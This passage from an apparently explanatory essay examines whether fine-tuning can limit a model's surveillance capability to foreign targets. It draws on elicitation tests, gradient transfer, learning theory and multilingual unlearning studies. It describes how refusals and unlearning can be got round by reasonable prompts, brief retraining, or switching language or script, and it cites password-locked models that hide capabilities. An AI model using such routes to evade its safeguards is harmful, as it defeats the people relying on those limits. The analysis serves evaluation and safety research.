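# Can Fine-Tuning Give an AI Model a Capability for One Target Population Only?

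## What it means for a capability to be limited to one population

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic says the improvements include a better command of the languages and dialects that matter to those agencies and a better understanding of intelligence documents. Under its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic may let selected agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but domestic surveillance remains forbidden.

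Such a limit could be imposed by the contract, the law and the software around the model, in which case the model itself would be just as able to study an American's messages as a foreigner's. Or it could be part of the model, as a skill that works on one group of people and fails on another. A capability's target population is the people it is used on, as distinct from the people who use the model. If an analyst asks Claude Gov to summarise a batch of intercepted messages, the analyst is a user and whoever wrote the messages is a target. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Whether developers can use it to build a target limit into a model is a technical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by "limit" and "capability".

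### How a model comes to have a skill

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine what it computes, and a large model has many billions of them. Ordinary training spreads a skill across a great many weights, without anyone writing it into a particular one.

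To train a model, the developer runs it on a piece of text, measures how much probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Pretraining, the first stage and the one that takes the most computing, repeats this over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with far less data, for instance a few thousand intelligence reports, each with a good summary attached. The model can already read and summarise, and the new examples adjust how it does so.

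Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, while fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. An operator can attach the adapter for one customer and detach it for another, and many adapters can share one base model, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Detaching an adapter removes only what it added, so the model can still do anything the base model could already do.

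Unlearning, by contrast, is training meant to remove knowledge or a skill from a model that already has it. In the strict sense, it removes the influence of a "forget set", a defined portion of the training data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the ideal result as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, and adds that large language models are too big for any method that guarantees this. Most methods therefore only approximate that result, and some achieve much less. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset, because much of what is now called unlearning only suppresses an answer or trains a refusal. That definition is difficult to apply to population limits, because identifying which documents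 taught a model to profile Americans, as opposed to people in general, is much harder than listing the documents that mention a certain virus.

### Who uses it, for what, and on whom

Promises about a model's limits come in three kinds. User scope restricts who may use the model, task scope restricts what kind of work it may do, and target scope restricts which people it may be used on. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) has an example of each. The limit on users is that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), get no service without a new agreement. The limit on tasks is that OpenAI rules out directing autonomous weapons. The limit on targets is that the Department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons.

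People often mistake one of these for another. The Intercept (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to widespread criticism of the deal by announcing stricter terms, including the assurance about the NSA. Critics worried that the government would use the models against Americans, and part of his answer was that the NSA would not be a customer. But excluding the NSA restricts only who can use the models. An analyst elsewhere in the Department could still give the model an American's purchased location records, and the separate clause on US persons addresses this. The NSA works mainly on foreign communications, so excluding it also prevents much foreign targeting, along with any domestic targeting.

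Anthropic's exception packs all three scopes into a few words: selected agencies (users), analysis (task), foreign (target). It is easy to hear "a model for foreign intelligence analysis" and picture a machine with foreignness somehow built in. Yet the work need not change with the target. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, backs lawful foreign intelligence and rejects mass domestic surveillance, which Anthropic's chief executive describes as assembling scattered records of movements, browsing and associations into a picture of a person's life. An analyst studying a foreign official would want much the same assembly. (The Pentagon went on to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company was still fighting in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon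 case*.)

Target scope is also the hardest of the three to check. An operator can verify a user at login and infer much of the task from the request. But the target is a third person who takes no part in the exchange, and the text may not mention their nationality or location.

### Three tests of a limit

Suppose a developer claims that a model can profile foreigners from their messages but cannot do the same for Americans. If someone tries a few American messages and gets poor results, that is some evidence for the claim, but the results could have several quite different explanations.

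*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) draws the most useful distinction, between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. In that paper, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In the paper's example, translating single words from French to English, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting or by further training.

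The paper calls this account informal, and people could disagree about what counts as "reasonable." For a target limit, though, a prompt that calls an American a foreigner or leaves out nationality is clearly reasonable, because it gives the model no help with the analysis. If the model then produces a good profile, it already had the capability.

It is much easier to prove that a model has a capability than to prove that it lacks one. One successful prompt proves that the model has it, but however many prompts fail, a hard-to-find one might still work, as Greenblatt and colleagues concede. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline. That definition is sensible for many purposes, but it does little to rule a capability out. If 99 prompts fail and one works, the average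 will be low, yet a user who knows the working prompt can still use the capability.

As Greenblatt and colleagues note, their definition also leaves out capabilities that no prompt reveals but that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Here, a capability is recoverable if it returns after a small, stated amount of further training. The definition must state the amount because, with enough data and computing power, further training could teach the skill to a model that never had it.

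Roland and colleagues, for example, state how much retraining they use to test whether a model has really lost a subject such as virology. They retrain it on 512 sequences of text from that subject, about half a million tokens, and then measure how well it predicts other text on the same subject. The models have 800 million weights and were trained on roughly 16 billion tokens, so the retraining uses about 1/32,000 as much data as the original training. The researchers report the result as a compute ratio, which compares the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary one did 60 percent of the way through its training. If the ratio jumps after retraining, that suggests the model still had the skill but it was hidden.

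Retraining tests need a control, because relearning a skill doesn't prove that the model still had it. Roland and colleagues expect that much more training would teach part of a subject even to models whose original training data never included it, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether fine-tuning uncovers a hidden capability or teaches it again. The restricted model can be compared with one that never learned the skill. If both learn it at the same pace, the retraining has taught it afresh, but if the restricted model learns much faster, a good part of the skill was still in its weights.

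A claimed limit can therefore face three tests, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The default test: ask for the task in the ordinary way. Does the model do it for the permitted population and fail for the excluded one?
2. The prompt test: does the failure persist under every reasonable prompt that a determined tester can find?
3. The retraining test: does it persist after a fixed budget of further training?

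All of them need results for both populations, because a model that fails on everybody has no limit specific to one population. Where fine-tuning is supposed to have added the skill, a useful measure is the transfer ratio, which is the gain on population B divided by the gain on population A after training on A alone. If training on foreign messages raises accuracy by 20 points on foreign messages and 15 on domestic ones, the ratio is 0.75. A limit inside the model would require a ratio near zero. It would also require the model to have been poor on population B before training, which the ratio doesn't measure because it counts only the gain.

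### Which test matters depends on access

Most users reach a model through a service that runs on the provider's computers. They can change the prompt and little else, so the prompt test is the relevant one for them. The default test covers only users who are not trying to get around the limit. It is still useful, since an honest analyst may go outside the target population by mistake, but it gives little evidence about whether the limit would stop a determined one.

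Some providers also sell fine-tuning through the service, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer submits training examples but never receives the weights. The retraining test begins to matter with this kind of access, although the provider can still inspect the examples and refuse the job.

The retraining test is the only one that matters much for people who hold the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how such people can fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, and undo earlier safety training. The developer cannot recall the copies. A limit that withstands clever prompting but can be removed with an afternoon of retraining therefore restricts customers of the service but hardly restricts anyone who has the weights.

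By this reasoning, the prompt test is the main one needed for the Pentagon's arrangement with OpenAI, because OpenAI describes the arrangement as cloud-only, with the company running its own safety software around the model. However, weights can leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. The maker also always holds the weights and may be pressed to lift the limit. Amodei wrote that the Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over private industry, to force the removal of Anthropic's safeguards. Whether a limit would withstand that kind of demand depends on how much work it would take the maker to lift it, and very little on the customer's own access.

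### Being able and being inclined

A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it tends not to. A model's disposition, also called its propensity, is what it tends to do or refuse. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate. It will probably do badly at persuasion tasks, but not because it lacks skill.

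They also argue that capabilities and dispositions need different mathematics. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. Too much of a disposition can cause failure, as can too little, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill-shaped curve with an ideal range in the middle. Willingness to answer fits this shape well, since a model used for intelligence work is useless to its customer if it refuses every classified document and has no limits of its own if it refuses nothing.

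Anthropic's list of improvements in Claude Gov includes both capabilities and dispositions. Proficiency in more dialects is a capability. The statement that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" describes a disposition, and a model could start to refuse less without learning anything new about intelligence work.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin that separates having a capability from using it. Under this definition, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so a model that declines to profile Americans may well have the capability to do so. It also has a gate, meaning any condition that switches a capability on for some inputs or users and off for others. A gate can be learned, like a trained refusal, or engineered, like a login screen.

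Gates are the usual way to restrict a model, and a gated model can easily pass the default test. Roland and colleagues observe that refusal training and output filters leave the underlying capability intact, so determined elicitation can still bring it out. A developer who reports that a model turns down domestic requests has therefore described its disposition. To support the stronger claim that the model lacks the skill for that population, the developer would need to show that it still fails when nothing inclines it to refuse.

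## The argument that a skill added for one target serves every target

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model that transcribes and summarises phone calls in Sudanese Arabic. A developer fine-tunes a general model on a few hours of such calls, and it gets much better at them. According to a simple argument, the agency now also has a better tool for listening to everybody else:

1. A skill is a procedure, and the target is one of its inputs.
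2. Training on population A improves parts of the model that also process population B.
3. Ordinary training has no term that penalises success on B.
4. So the skill improves for B as well.

The claim that a skill is a procedure is a conceptual proposal about what to count as a skill, and we can test it by seeing how well it fits actual cases. The claim about shared parts is empirical, and it could hold for one pair of populations and fail for another. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalise success on B, which anyone can check by reading the loss function it minimises. But the conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that the same training doesn't harm B more than it helps. This assumption is empirical too, and sometimes false.

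### Who benefits from a dialect model

Some software skills are general procedures. A program that sorts names alphabetically, for example, works on any list. Transcription fits this description less well, because a model with an excellent general procedure will still fail on a dialect whose words were not in its training data. Fine-tuning on Sudanese calls adds some general skill and some knowledge of the population, and makes the model somewhat less likely to refuse the work. These changes benefit different people.

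The general skill includes coping with a poor phone connection, telling speakers apart, and finding the one important sentence in ten minutes of family news. None of this depends on Sudan. If the model gets better at it, the model also gets better at summarising calls in Texas English, provided it can transcribe Texas English, which it almost certainly could before fine-tuning.

Knowledge of the population covers the sounds, vocabulary, grammar and spelling of its dialect, Sudanese Arabic. This knowledge is of little use in Texas, but it helps with everyone who speaks the dialect. Hamed (2026), in *What Is in a WER?*, notes that the dialect has tens of millions of speakers in Sudan and in a large diaspora. Some of them are presumably American citizens rather than foreigners. The knowledge can also help with neighbouring dialects. Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Dialect Matters*,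 trained a speech model on Marwari alone and got about 30 errors per 100 words on Jaipuri, a related Indian dialect that was not in the training data.

The training examples also affect the model's willingness, which is a disposition. Each one pairs a stranger's private call with a helpful summary, so a model that used to hesitate over such requests will probably hesitate less. The closest evidence on whether this change would be limited to Sudanese calls concerns topics rather than populations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe medical advice and found that the models also gave unsafe advice about home repairs. The more often a model gave unsafe medical advice, the more often it gave unsafe repair advice, and on a suitable scale the results for all five lay close to a single line. Changing common training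 settings mostly moved a model along that line. If a change in disposition spreads from medical advice to home repairs, it would be surprising if it were limited to calls from one population.

Hamed also reports a test of how far dialect training spreads, and the result counts against the argument. The experiment used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with a LoRA adapter trained on three hours of Sudanese television from two programmes. It measured word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, adds or leaves out, as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. For new speakers on the same programmes, the rate fell from 83.2 to 43.0. On a different collection of Sudanese broadcasts, it went from 70.1 to 71.5, a change well within the noise, so the gain did not measurably extend even to these other speakers of the same dialect.

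Spelling explains part of this. Dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling, and the training transcripts write the word for "and" separately, while most transcripts in the other collection attach it to the next word. The model learned the first convention, which counted as errors on the other collection. When Hamed converted everything to one spelling before scoring, training reduced the error rate on the other collection from 63.2 to 58.8, but the reduction was still not statistically significant. The test on the original programmes is also small, with five speakers, three of whom contribute 87 percent of the words.

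Even what looks like a general skill may not transfer to another target. Before training, the model sometimes got stuck repeating a word. This happened in six of the 369 clips from the television programmes, and those six accounted for 23 percent of its errors there. After training, it no longer happened in any of the television clips. The trained model still seems to have repeated itself on the other collection, since an exploratory rule that collapsed repeated phrases cut its error rate there from 58.8 to 53.1.

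So fine-tuning can have narrow effects unintentionally. This does little to help a developer who has promised to limit a capability by nationality, since the improvement was limited to a television archive rather than to people of one nationality.

A better counterexample is a skill made almost entirely of population-specific knowledge. A smuggling ring might use a private code in which a wedding means a shipment and football clubs stand for ports. A developer trains a model on a few hundred decoded messages, and it learns something close to a lookup table. Nobody outside the ring uses the code, so the training doesn't help the model decode anyone else's messages. It seems better to accept that the argument fails here than to defend it by calling table lookup a general procedure and the table just another input. That defense would work for any skill, so the premise would no longer predict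 anything about transfer.

Still, the added skill in this case works on anyone who uses the code, whatever their nationality. If an American joins the ring, the model can read the American's messages too, but the skill is no use against a foreigner who never learns the code. Most of what an agency wants from a model also depends less on specialized knowledge like a codebook. Working out from a year of messages who someone's friends are and what they are worried about takes a lot of general skill and perhaps a little local knowledge.

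### When a training step on A helps B

The claim about shared parts has a more exact form. Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which follows a gradient. A gradient is a list with one number for every weight, giving how fast the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises as that weight rises. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on population A, g_B the gradient of the loss on population B, and η the size of the step. A step on A subtracts η times g_A from the weights, and the loss on B then changes by about

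change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If A and B mostly require the same changes to the weights, the dot product is positive and the loss on B falls. If they mostly require opposite changes, the loss on B rises. A weight that affects only A contributes nothing, because its entry in g_B is zero.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive this formula for single examples in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that A and B can equally be tasks or whole bodies of data. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent, so it needs adjusting for optimisers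 such as Adam, which rescale the steps and are common in fine-tuning. It also covers only one step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps in a training run.

The formula shows why training on A doesn't necessarily help B, even when both use the same weights. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the effect transfer when the dot product is positive and interference when it is negative. More shared weights increase the potential for both. An example from Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, shows how they can occur together. Suppose a program labels words by part of speech, first in the *Wall Street Journal* and then in reviews of computer hardware. "The" has the same label in both, so training on the newspaper helps. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper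 and a noun in the reviews, so the same training can hurt.

There is fairly good evidence that models use some of the same parts for different groups of people, at least where the groups differ by language. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that multilingual models use overlapping sets of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, to match verbs to their subjects in languages that conjugate verbs. The shared heads behaved similarly across these languages. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) sorted weights into a core that matters across three languages and others that matter more for one of them. But it treats this difference as a matter of degree, since a "language-specific" weight may also help with the other languages.

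Even unrelated skills can share weights. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two families of puzzles that depended on different parts of the input. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover the skill for one family with brief retraining. Often some of the skill for the other family came back too. The amount of overlap varied a lot with the random seed, and in some networks the two skills separated cleanly. These are toy puzzles, but the results suggest that a developer can't tell from the subject matter alone whether two skills use the same weights.

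One overall dot product doesn't settle the question either. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) tracked the gradients for mathematics and for question answering while training one model on both. Over the whole model, the cosine between them (the dot product rescaled to run from −1 to 1) stayed close to zero. But the gradients consistently conflicted in some components and consistently reinforced each other in others. An overall dot product near zero may therefore mean that A and B share little, or that they share a lot and the effects cancel.

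### No penalty, but no protection either

When a developer fine-tunes a model on Sudanese calls, the loss includes only the errors on those calls, so it doesn't reward the model for doing badly on American ones. A developer can depart from ordinary training and add such a reward. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this by subtracting the error on unauthorised data from the loss.

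The same omission leaves B unprotected. Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, first trained Whisper on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, and reached a word error rate of about 46%. They then trained copies of that model on dialects, and the average error rate on standard Arabic rose to about 59%. Nothing in the loss penalised success on standard Arabic, but fitting the dialects required different weights, and the dialect training included no standard Arabic examples to limit the change.

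They also found that training on some dialects, including Egyptian, particularly harmed performance on others. *Casablanca* (2024) looks more favourable to transfer, since a Whisper model tuned on Egyptian Arabic outperformed models tuned on other Arabic data for every dialect tested except Moroccan and Algerian. The two results may not conflict, because a model can outperform models tuned on other data on a dialect and still do worse on that dialect than it did before tuning.

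Sometimes B neither gains nor suffers. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), one training objective made a model better at matching images to descriptions in the domain it trained on, but not in domains held out of the training. The argument therefore supports only an expectation that B will usually gain something where the task is largely the same for both populations. Exceptions are common enough that a developer has to measure the effect on B.

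### The transfer ratio

The obvious measurement is the transfer ratio, the gain on B divided by the gain on A. For an error rate, the gain is the amount by which the rate falls. The ratio is negative if B gets worse. For a single small training step, the gradient formula gives a ratio of (g_A · g_B) / (g_A · g_A).

The ratio is reliable only if the scores in it are. In Hamed's raw figures, the model gains 40.2 points on the television programmes and loses 1.4 on the other collection, for a ratio of about −0.03. After the correction for spelling, the gains are 32.0 and 4.4 and the ratio is 0.14. The way "and" is written can therefore change the ratio's sign, although neither ratio is clearly different from zero.

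In that calculation, population B is also Sudanese. If the developer had tested only American calls and got a ratio near zero, the skill would have seemed limited to the target population, even though the gain had not reached other Sudanese recordings either. To show that a skill is specific to a population, a developer needs a ratio near zero for the excluded population and a high ratio on new material from the permitted one, gathered by other people in other circumstances.

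And because the ratio counts only gains, it will be tiny if the model already transcribes American English almost perfectly.

### What learning theory guarantees

Could a developer skip the measurements and prove that a model trained on A must fail on B? The best-known theorem on the subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used on another's. With high probability, the error on B is no greater than the sum of four quantities:

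- the error on A;
- half of a divergence, which measures how different the inputs from A and B look to classifiers of the kind in use;
- an allowance for having estimated that divergence from a limited sample;
- the combined error, on A and B together, of the single classifier that does best on both.

Suppose these come to 5, 20, 2 and 4 percentage points. Then the error on B is at most 31 percent, but it could also be 5 percent or zero. A developer who wants to guarantee failure on B needs a lower bound on the error, which the theorem doesn't provide. Choosing populations that look very different raises only the upper bound, perhaps beyond 100 percent, where it rules out nothing.

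Some related theorems give a lower limit on the error on B as well as an upper one, but they don't help either. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard form in which accuracy on A and accuracy on B can't differ by more than the distance between the two populations. If the error on A is 5 percent, the error on B, here Americans, must be at least 5 percent minus that distance. This minimum can never be higher than 5 percent, which is too low to show that the model fails on Americans.

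The theorem can rule out a population limit in some cases but can never establish one, so its ceiling is more useful to someone who doubts a claimed limit. Ben-David and colleagues show that this kind of divergence can be estimated by training a classifier to tell inputs from A and inputs from B apart. If the classifier can barely do so, the divergence is small. If some single classifier would also do well at the task on both populations, low error on A guarantees low error on B. A model that still works on its permitted population then cannot have an internal limit that stops it from working on the other.

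*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a more useful kind of floor, a lower bound on the joint error over A and B. If a model does well on A, a high joint error has to come from B. But the bound applies to methods that try to represent both populations in the same way, and it matters only when the right answers occur in different proportions in the two. The paper also constructs a case where a model does well on A, represents A and B alike and still fails on B. These results show that failure on B is possible, but they don't let a developer promise it for a particular pair of populations.

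In practice, accuracy on A and accuracy on B tend to improve together. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For many pairs of datasets, including satellite photographs from different years and regions, the rescaled accuracies lay close to a straight line, so a model that did better on A predictably did better on B. This pattern is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them.

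The clearest exception was detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95 percent accuracy on samples from the hospitals in their training data scored from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent on samples from a hospital they had not seen. Much of the difference between hospitals was in how they stained and photographed the tissue. So a model can excel on A and be useless on B by accident, and nobody could tell from its results on A alone.

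### A model with three weights

A toy model illustrates the argument. It has a shared weight s, a weight a that affects only population A, and a weight b that affects only population B. Daumé used the same division into general and specific parts to adapt language software to new kinds of text. The model predicts s + a for anyone in A and s + b for anyone in B, and the correct answer is 1 for both. All weights start at 0 and the loss is the squared error, so the loss starts at 1 for each population.

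The weights s and a have the same effect on the prediction for A, so training on A alone raises them together until each is 0.5 and the prediction is 1. The weight b does not change, but the prediction for B becomes 0.5, and the squared error on B falls from 1 to 0.25.

The gradient formula predicts the effect of the first training step. In the order s, a, b, the gradient for A is (−2, −2, 0) and the gradient for B is (−2, 0, −2), so their dot product is 4. With a step size of 0.01, the loss on B should fall by about 0.04, and the exact figure is 0.0396. Even in a model this simple, the transfer ratio depends on when one measures it. For a very small step it is 4/8, or 0.5, since g_A · g_A is 8. Over the full run it is 0.75, because the loss on A falls by 1 and the loss on B by 0.75.

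A developer who wants the model to fail on B can train it to output 1 for A and 0 for B. Many settings of the weights produce these outputs, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is s = 1/3, a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. The shared weight s still carries some of the skill, and b cancels it for population B. If someone deletes b, the prediction for B rises to 1/3, and its squared error relative to the correct output of 1 falls from 1 to about 0.44.

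| What the developer does | s | a | b | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trains on A alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Also requires an output of 0 on B | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Does that, then deletes b | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| Trains a alone, with s frozen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

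The masked solution has larger weights than the one from training on A alone, with a sum of squares of 0.67 against 0.5. But training the model to be right on both populations also gives 0.67. Failure on B therefore takes additional training, but the toy example gives no reason to think that failing there is harder to learn than succeeding.

The results also depend on A and B having the same correct answer. If the answer for B were −1, as with "monitor" the verb and "monitor" the noun, training on A would raise the squared error on B from 1 to 2.25. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) analyzes a more complex case, networks with several layers but only linear operations, where learning a second task also helps or harms the first depending on how closely the two align.

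The developer could instead freeze s and train only a. Then a rises to 1, the model is right about A, and nothing changes for B. The transfer ratio is zero without any masking, so there is nothing to delete that would bring back a hidden skill. Of these options, only this one adds a skill for A without adding any of it for B.

The toy model illustrates the argument but proves nothing about large models. Its weights are labeled, whereas the developer of a language model has no list of which weights are shared. Still, something like freezing s is possible at a larger scale. *GAIN* (2026) describes a way of adapting a language model to one domain that barely changed its performance on a separate text-prediction test. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed between 13.90 and 13.92. LoRA raised it from 13.90 to 16.21.

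But keeping the score on B unchanged does little to limit the model's ability on B if that score was already good. Unlike the toy model, a pretrained model does not start from zero. If pretraining has already brought s to 0.8, the squared error on B is only 0.04 before fine-tuning, and it will still be 0.04 after a developer freezes s and trains a perfectly.

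## How far training on one population helps on another

A pretrained model already has some skill with most populations, so researchers can't easily tell how much of its ability on one population came from fine-tuning on another. They can avoid this problem by teaching the model information that it has not seen before. TOFU, a dataset for research on unlearning, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. If a model learns about these authors in English and can then answer questions about them in Turkish, the knowledge has transferred between the two languages.

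Language is an imperfect stand-in for a target population, since many Americans speak Arabic and many foreigners write in English. But a researcher can change the language of a question and keep everything else the same, which is much harder to do with nationality.

### Teaching a fact in one language

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment across 174 combinations of language and script, counting traditional and simplified Chinese separately. They fine-tuned copies of three small open models, from the Aya, Qwen and Llama families, on the invented biographies, each copy in one of 27 languages. They then tested each of the 81 resulting models in the other languages.

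A model's score is based on the probability it assigns to each token of the correct answer, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The score is adjusted for answer length and runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised it by an average of 0.82 across the three families when the question and answer were both in the training language. The average gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were. The transfer ratios are therefore about 0.57 for changing the question's language and 0.11 for changing the language of both.

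So understanding carries over much better than production. A model that learned in English that an author writes crime novels may recognise a Hausa question about her, which is enough to retrieve the fact. But to answer in Hausa, it must also produce a Hausa phrase that was not in its training data. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a model that would have phrased the answer differently loses points.

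Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, got a similar result using a score based on meaning rather than exact wording. They taught a Qwen model facts about the invented authors in English, and it scored 93 on English questions but only 11 on German ones. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The same instruction added 27 to 30 points for questions in Chinese, Russian and Turkish. For many of these questions, the model could find the right fact but couldn't express it in the language of the question. The effect was weaker for facts taught in Chinese, where answering in Chinese added only 10 to 12 points.

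An instruction to answer in English doesn't supply the fact, so it counts as a reasonable prompt. By the earlier definitions, the model possessed an ability it did not exhibit by default.

I would expect the higher ratio to be the better guide for an American agency if there weren't one difference in what is learned.

The agency's analysts want summaries in English whoever the target is, so changing the target changes only the language of the input. But these experiments taught facts, while the agency mostly wants skills. A fact about one invented author is very specific, and a skill such as summarising could well transfer more widely.

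The gains also vary widely around the averages. Of the 174 combinations, 101 involve languages with little text available for training, and the models can barely use some of these languages. When question and answer both changed language, Danish gained about 0.30 in the Aya models and Spanish about 0.27 in the Qwen models, while the Llama models averaged only 0.03. Skow and colleagues also measure these gains against the original model, which had not been trained on any TOFU biographies, so some of the gain may come from learning the style of the answers.

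### Removing a fact in one language

Skow and colleagues then tried to delete a tenth of the authors again, using the language in which the model had learned about them. For comparison, they trained a control model on the other nine tenths only. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the share of access left after unlearning is

access left = (p after unlearning − p in the control) / (p before unlearning − p in the control)

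A value of 0 means the model does no better than the control, and 1 means the unlearning achieved nothing. The three methods tested were SimNPO, which trains the model to give the unwanted answers less probability; GradDiff, which raises the error on the facts to delete while lowering it on the facts to keep; and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted facts.

| Method | Removed in the training language | Removed in other languages, on average | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
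|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

(Figures above 100 percent mean that the model gave the right answer less probability than the control did.)

On average, removal carries over fairly well. But these percentages are relative to what had reached each language before removal, which was often little, so they can't be compared with the transfer ratio of 0.11. The average also matters less for removal than for teaching, because someone who wants a deleted fact needs only one language in which it survives. With RMU, a typical model kept about three quarters of its access in the language where removal worked worst. That language was often a major one, such as Russian, which was the worst for 27 of the 70 models in this comparison.

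Removal works much less well if the model learned the facts in several languages. In another experiment, Skow and colleagues taught each model the facts in six languages at once, then used SimNPO in only one of them. The models kept about 82 percent of their access in the other five languages, averaged over nine models and every choice of language. When the facts had been taught in a single language, the same method removed about 82 percent of the access in the other languages. Widely known facts appear in many languages in pretraining data, so the six-language experiment probably represents them better.

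The researchers also had the models write out answers. After unlearning in English alone, 55 percent of the answers still gave in full the facts that were meant to be deleted. Unlearning in all six languages cut this to 14 percent but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3 to 17 percent.

Adding knowledge in one language tends to spread some of it to others, while removing it in one language often leaves it reachable in others. Both tendencies make it harder for a developer to control which populations a capability covers, even though deleting something in English while keeping it in Russian might look like a way to limit it to one population.

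One of the study's examples suggests why such a limit would work poorly. After unlearning with Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, the probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's usual script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The limit depends on the alphabet, so anyone can get around it by typing the question in the other script. A limit on English-language targets would presumably have the same weakness, because a user could translate their messages first.

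### Related languages and shared scripts

In most of the studies, removal carries over better between similar languages, but the findings differ on which similarities matter. Xiang and colleagues chose five languages to separate the effects of language family and alphabet. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. The model scored 90 on facts taught in German. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 41 points, compared with 10 for unlearning in Russian, 8 in Turkish and 3 in Chinese.

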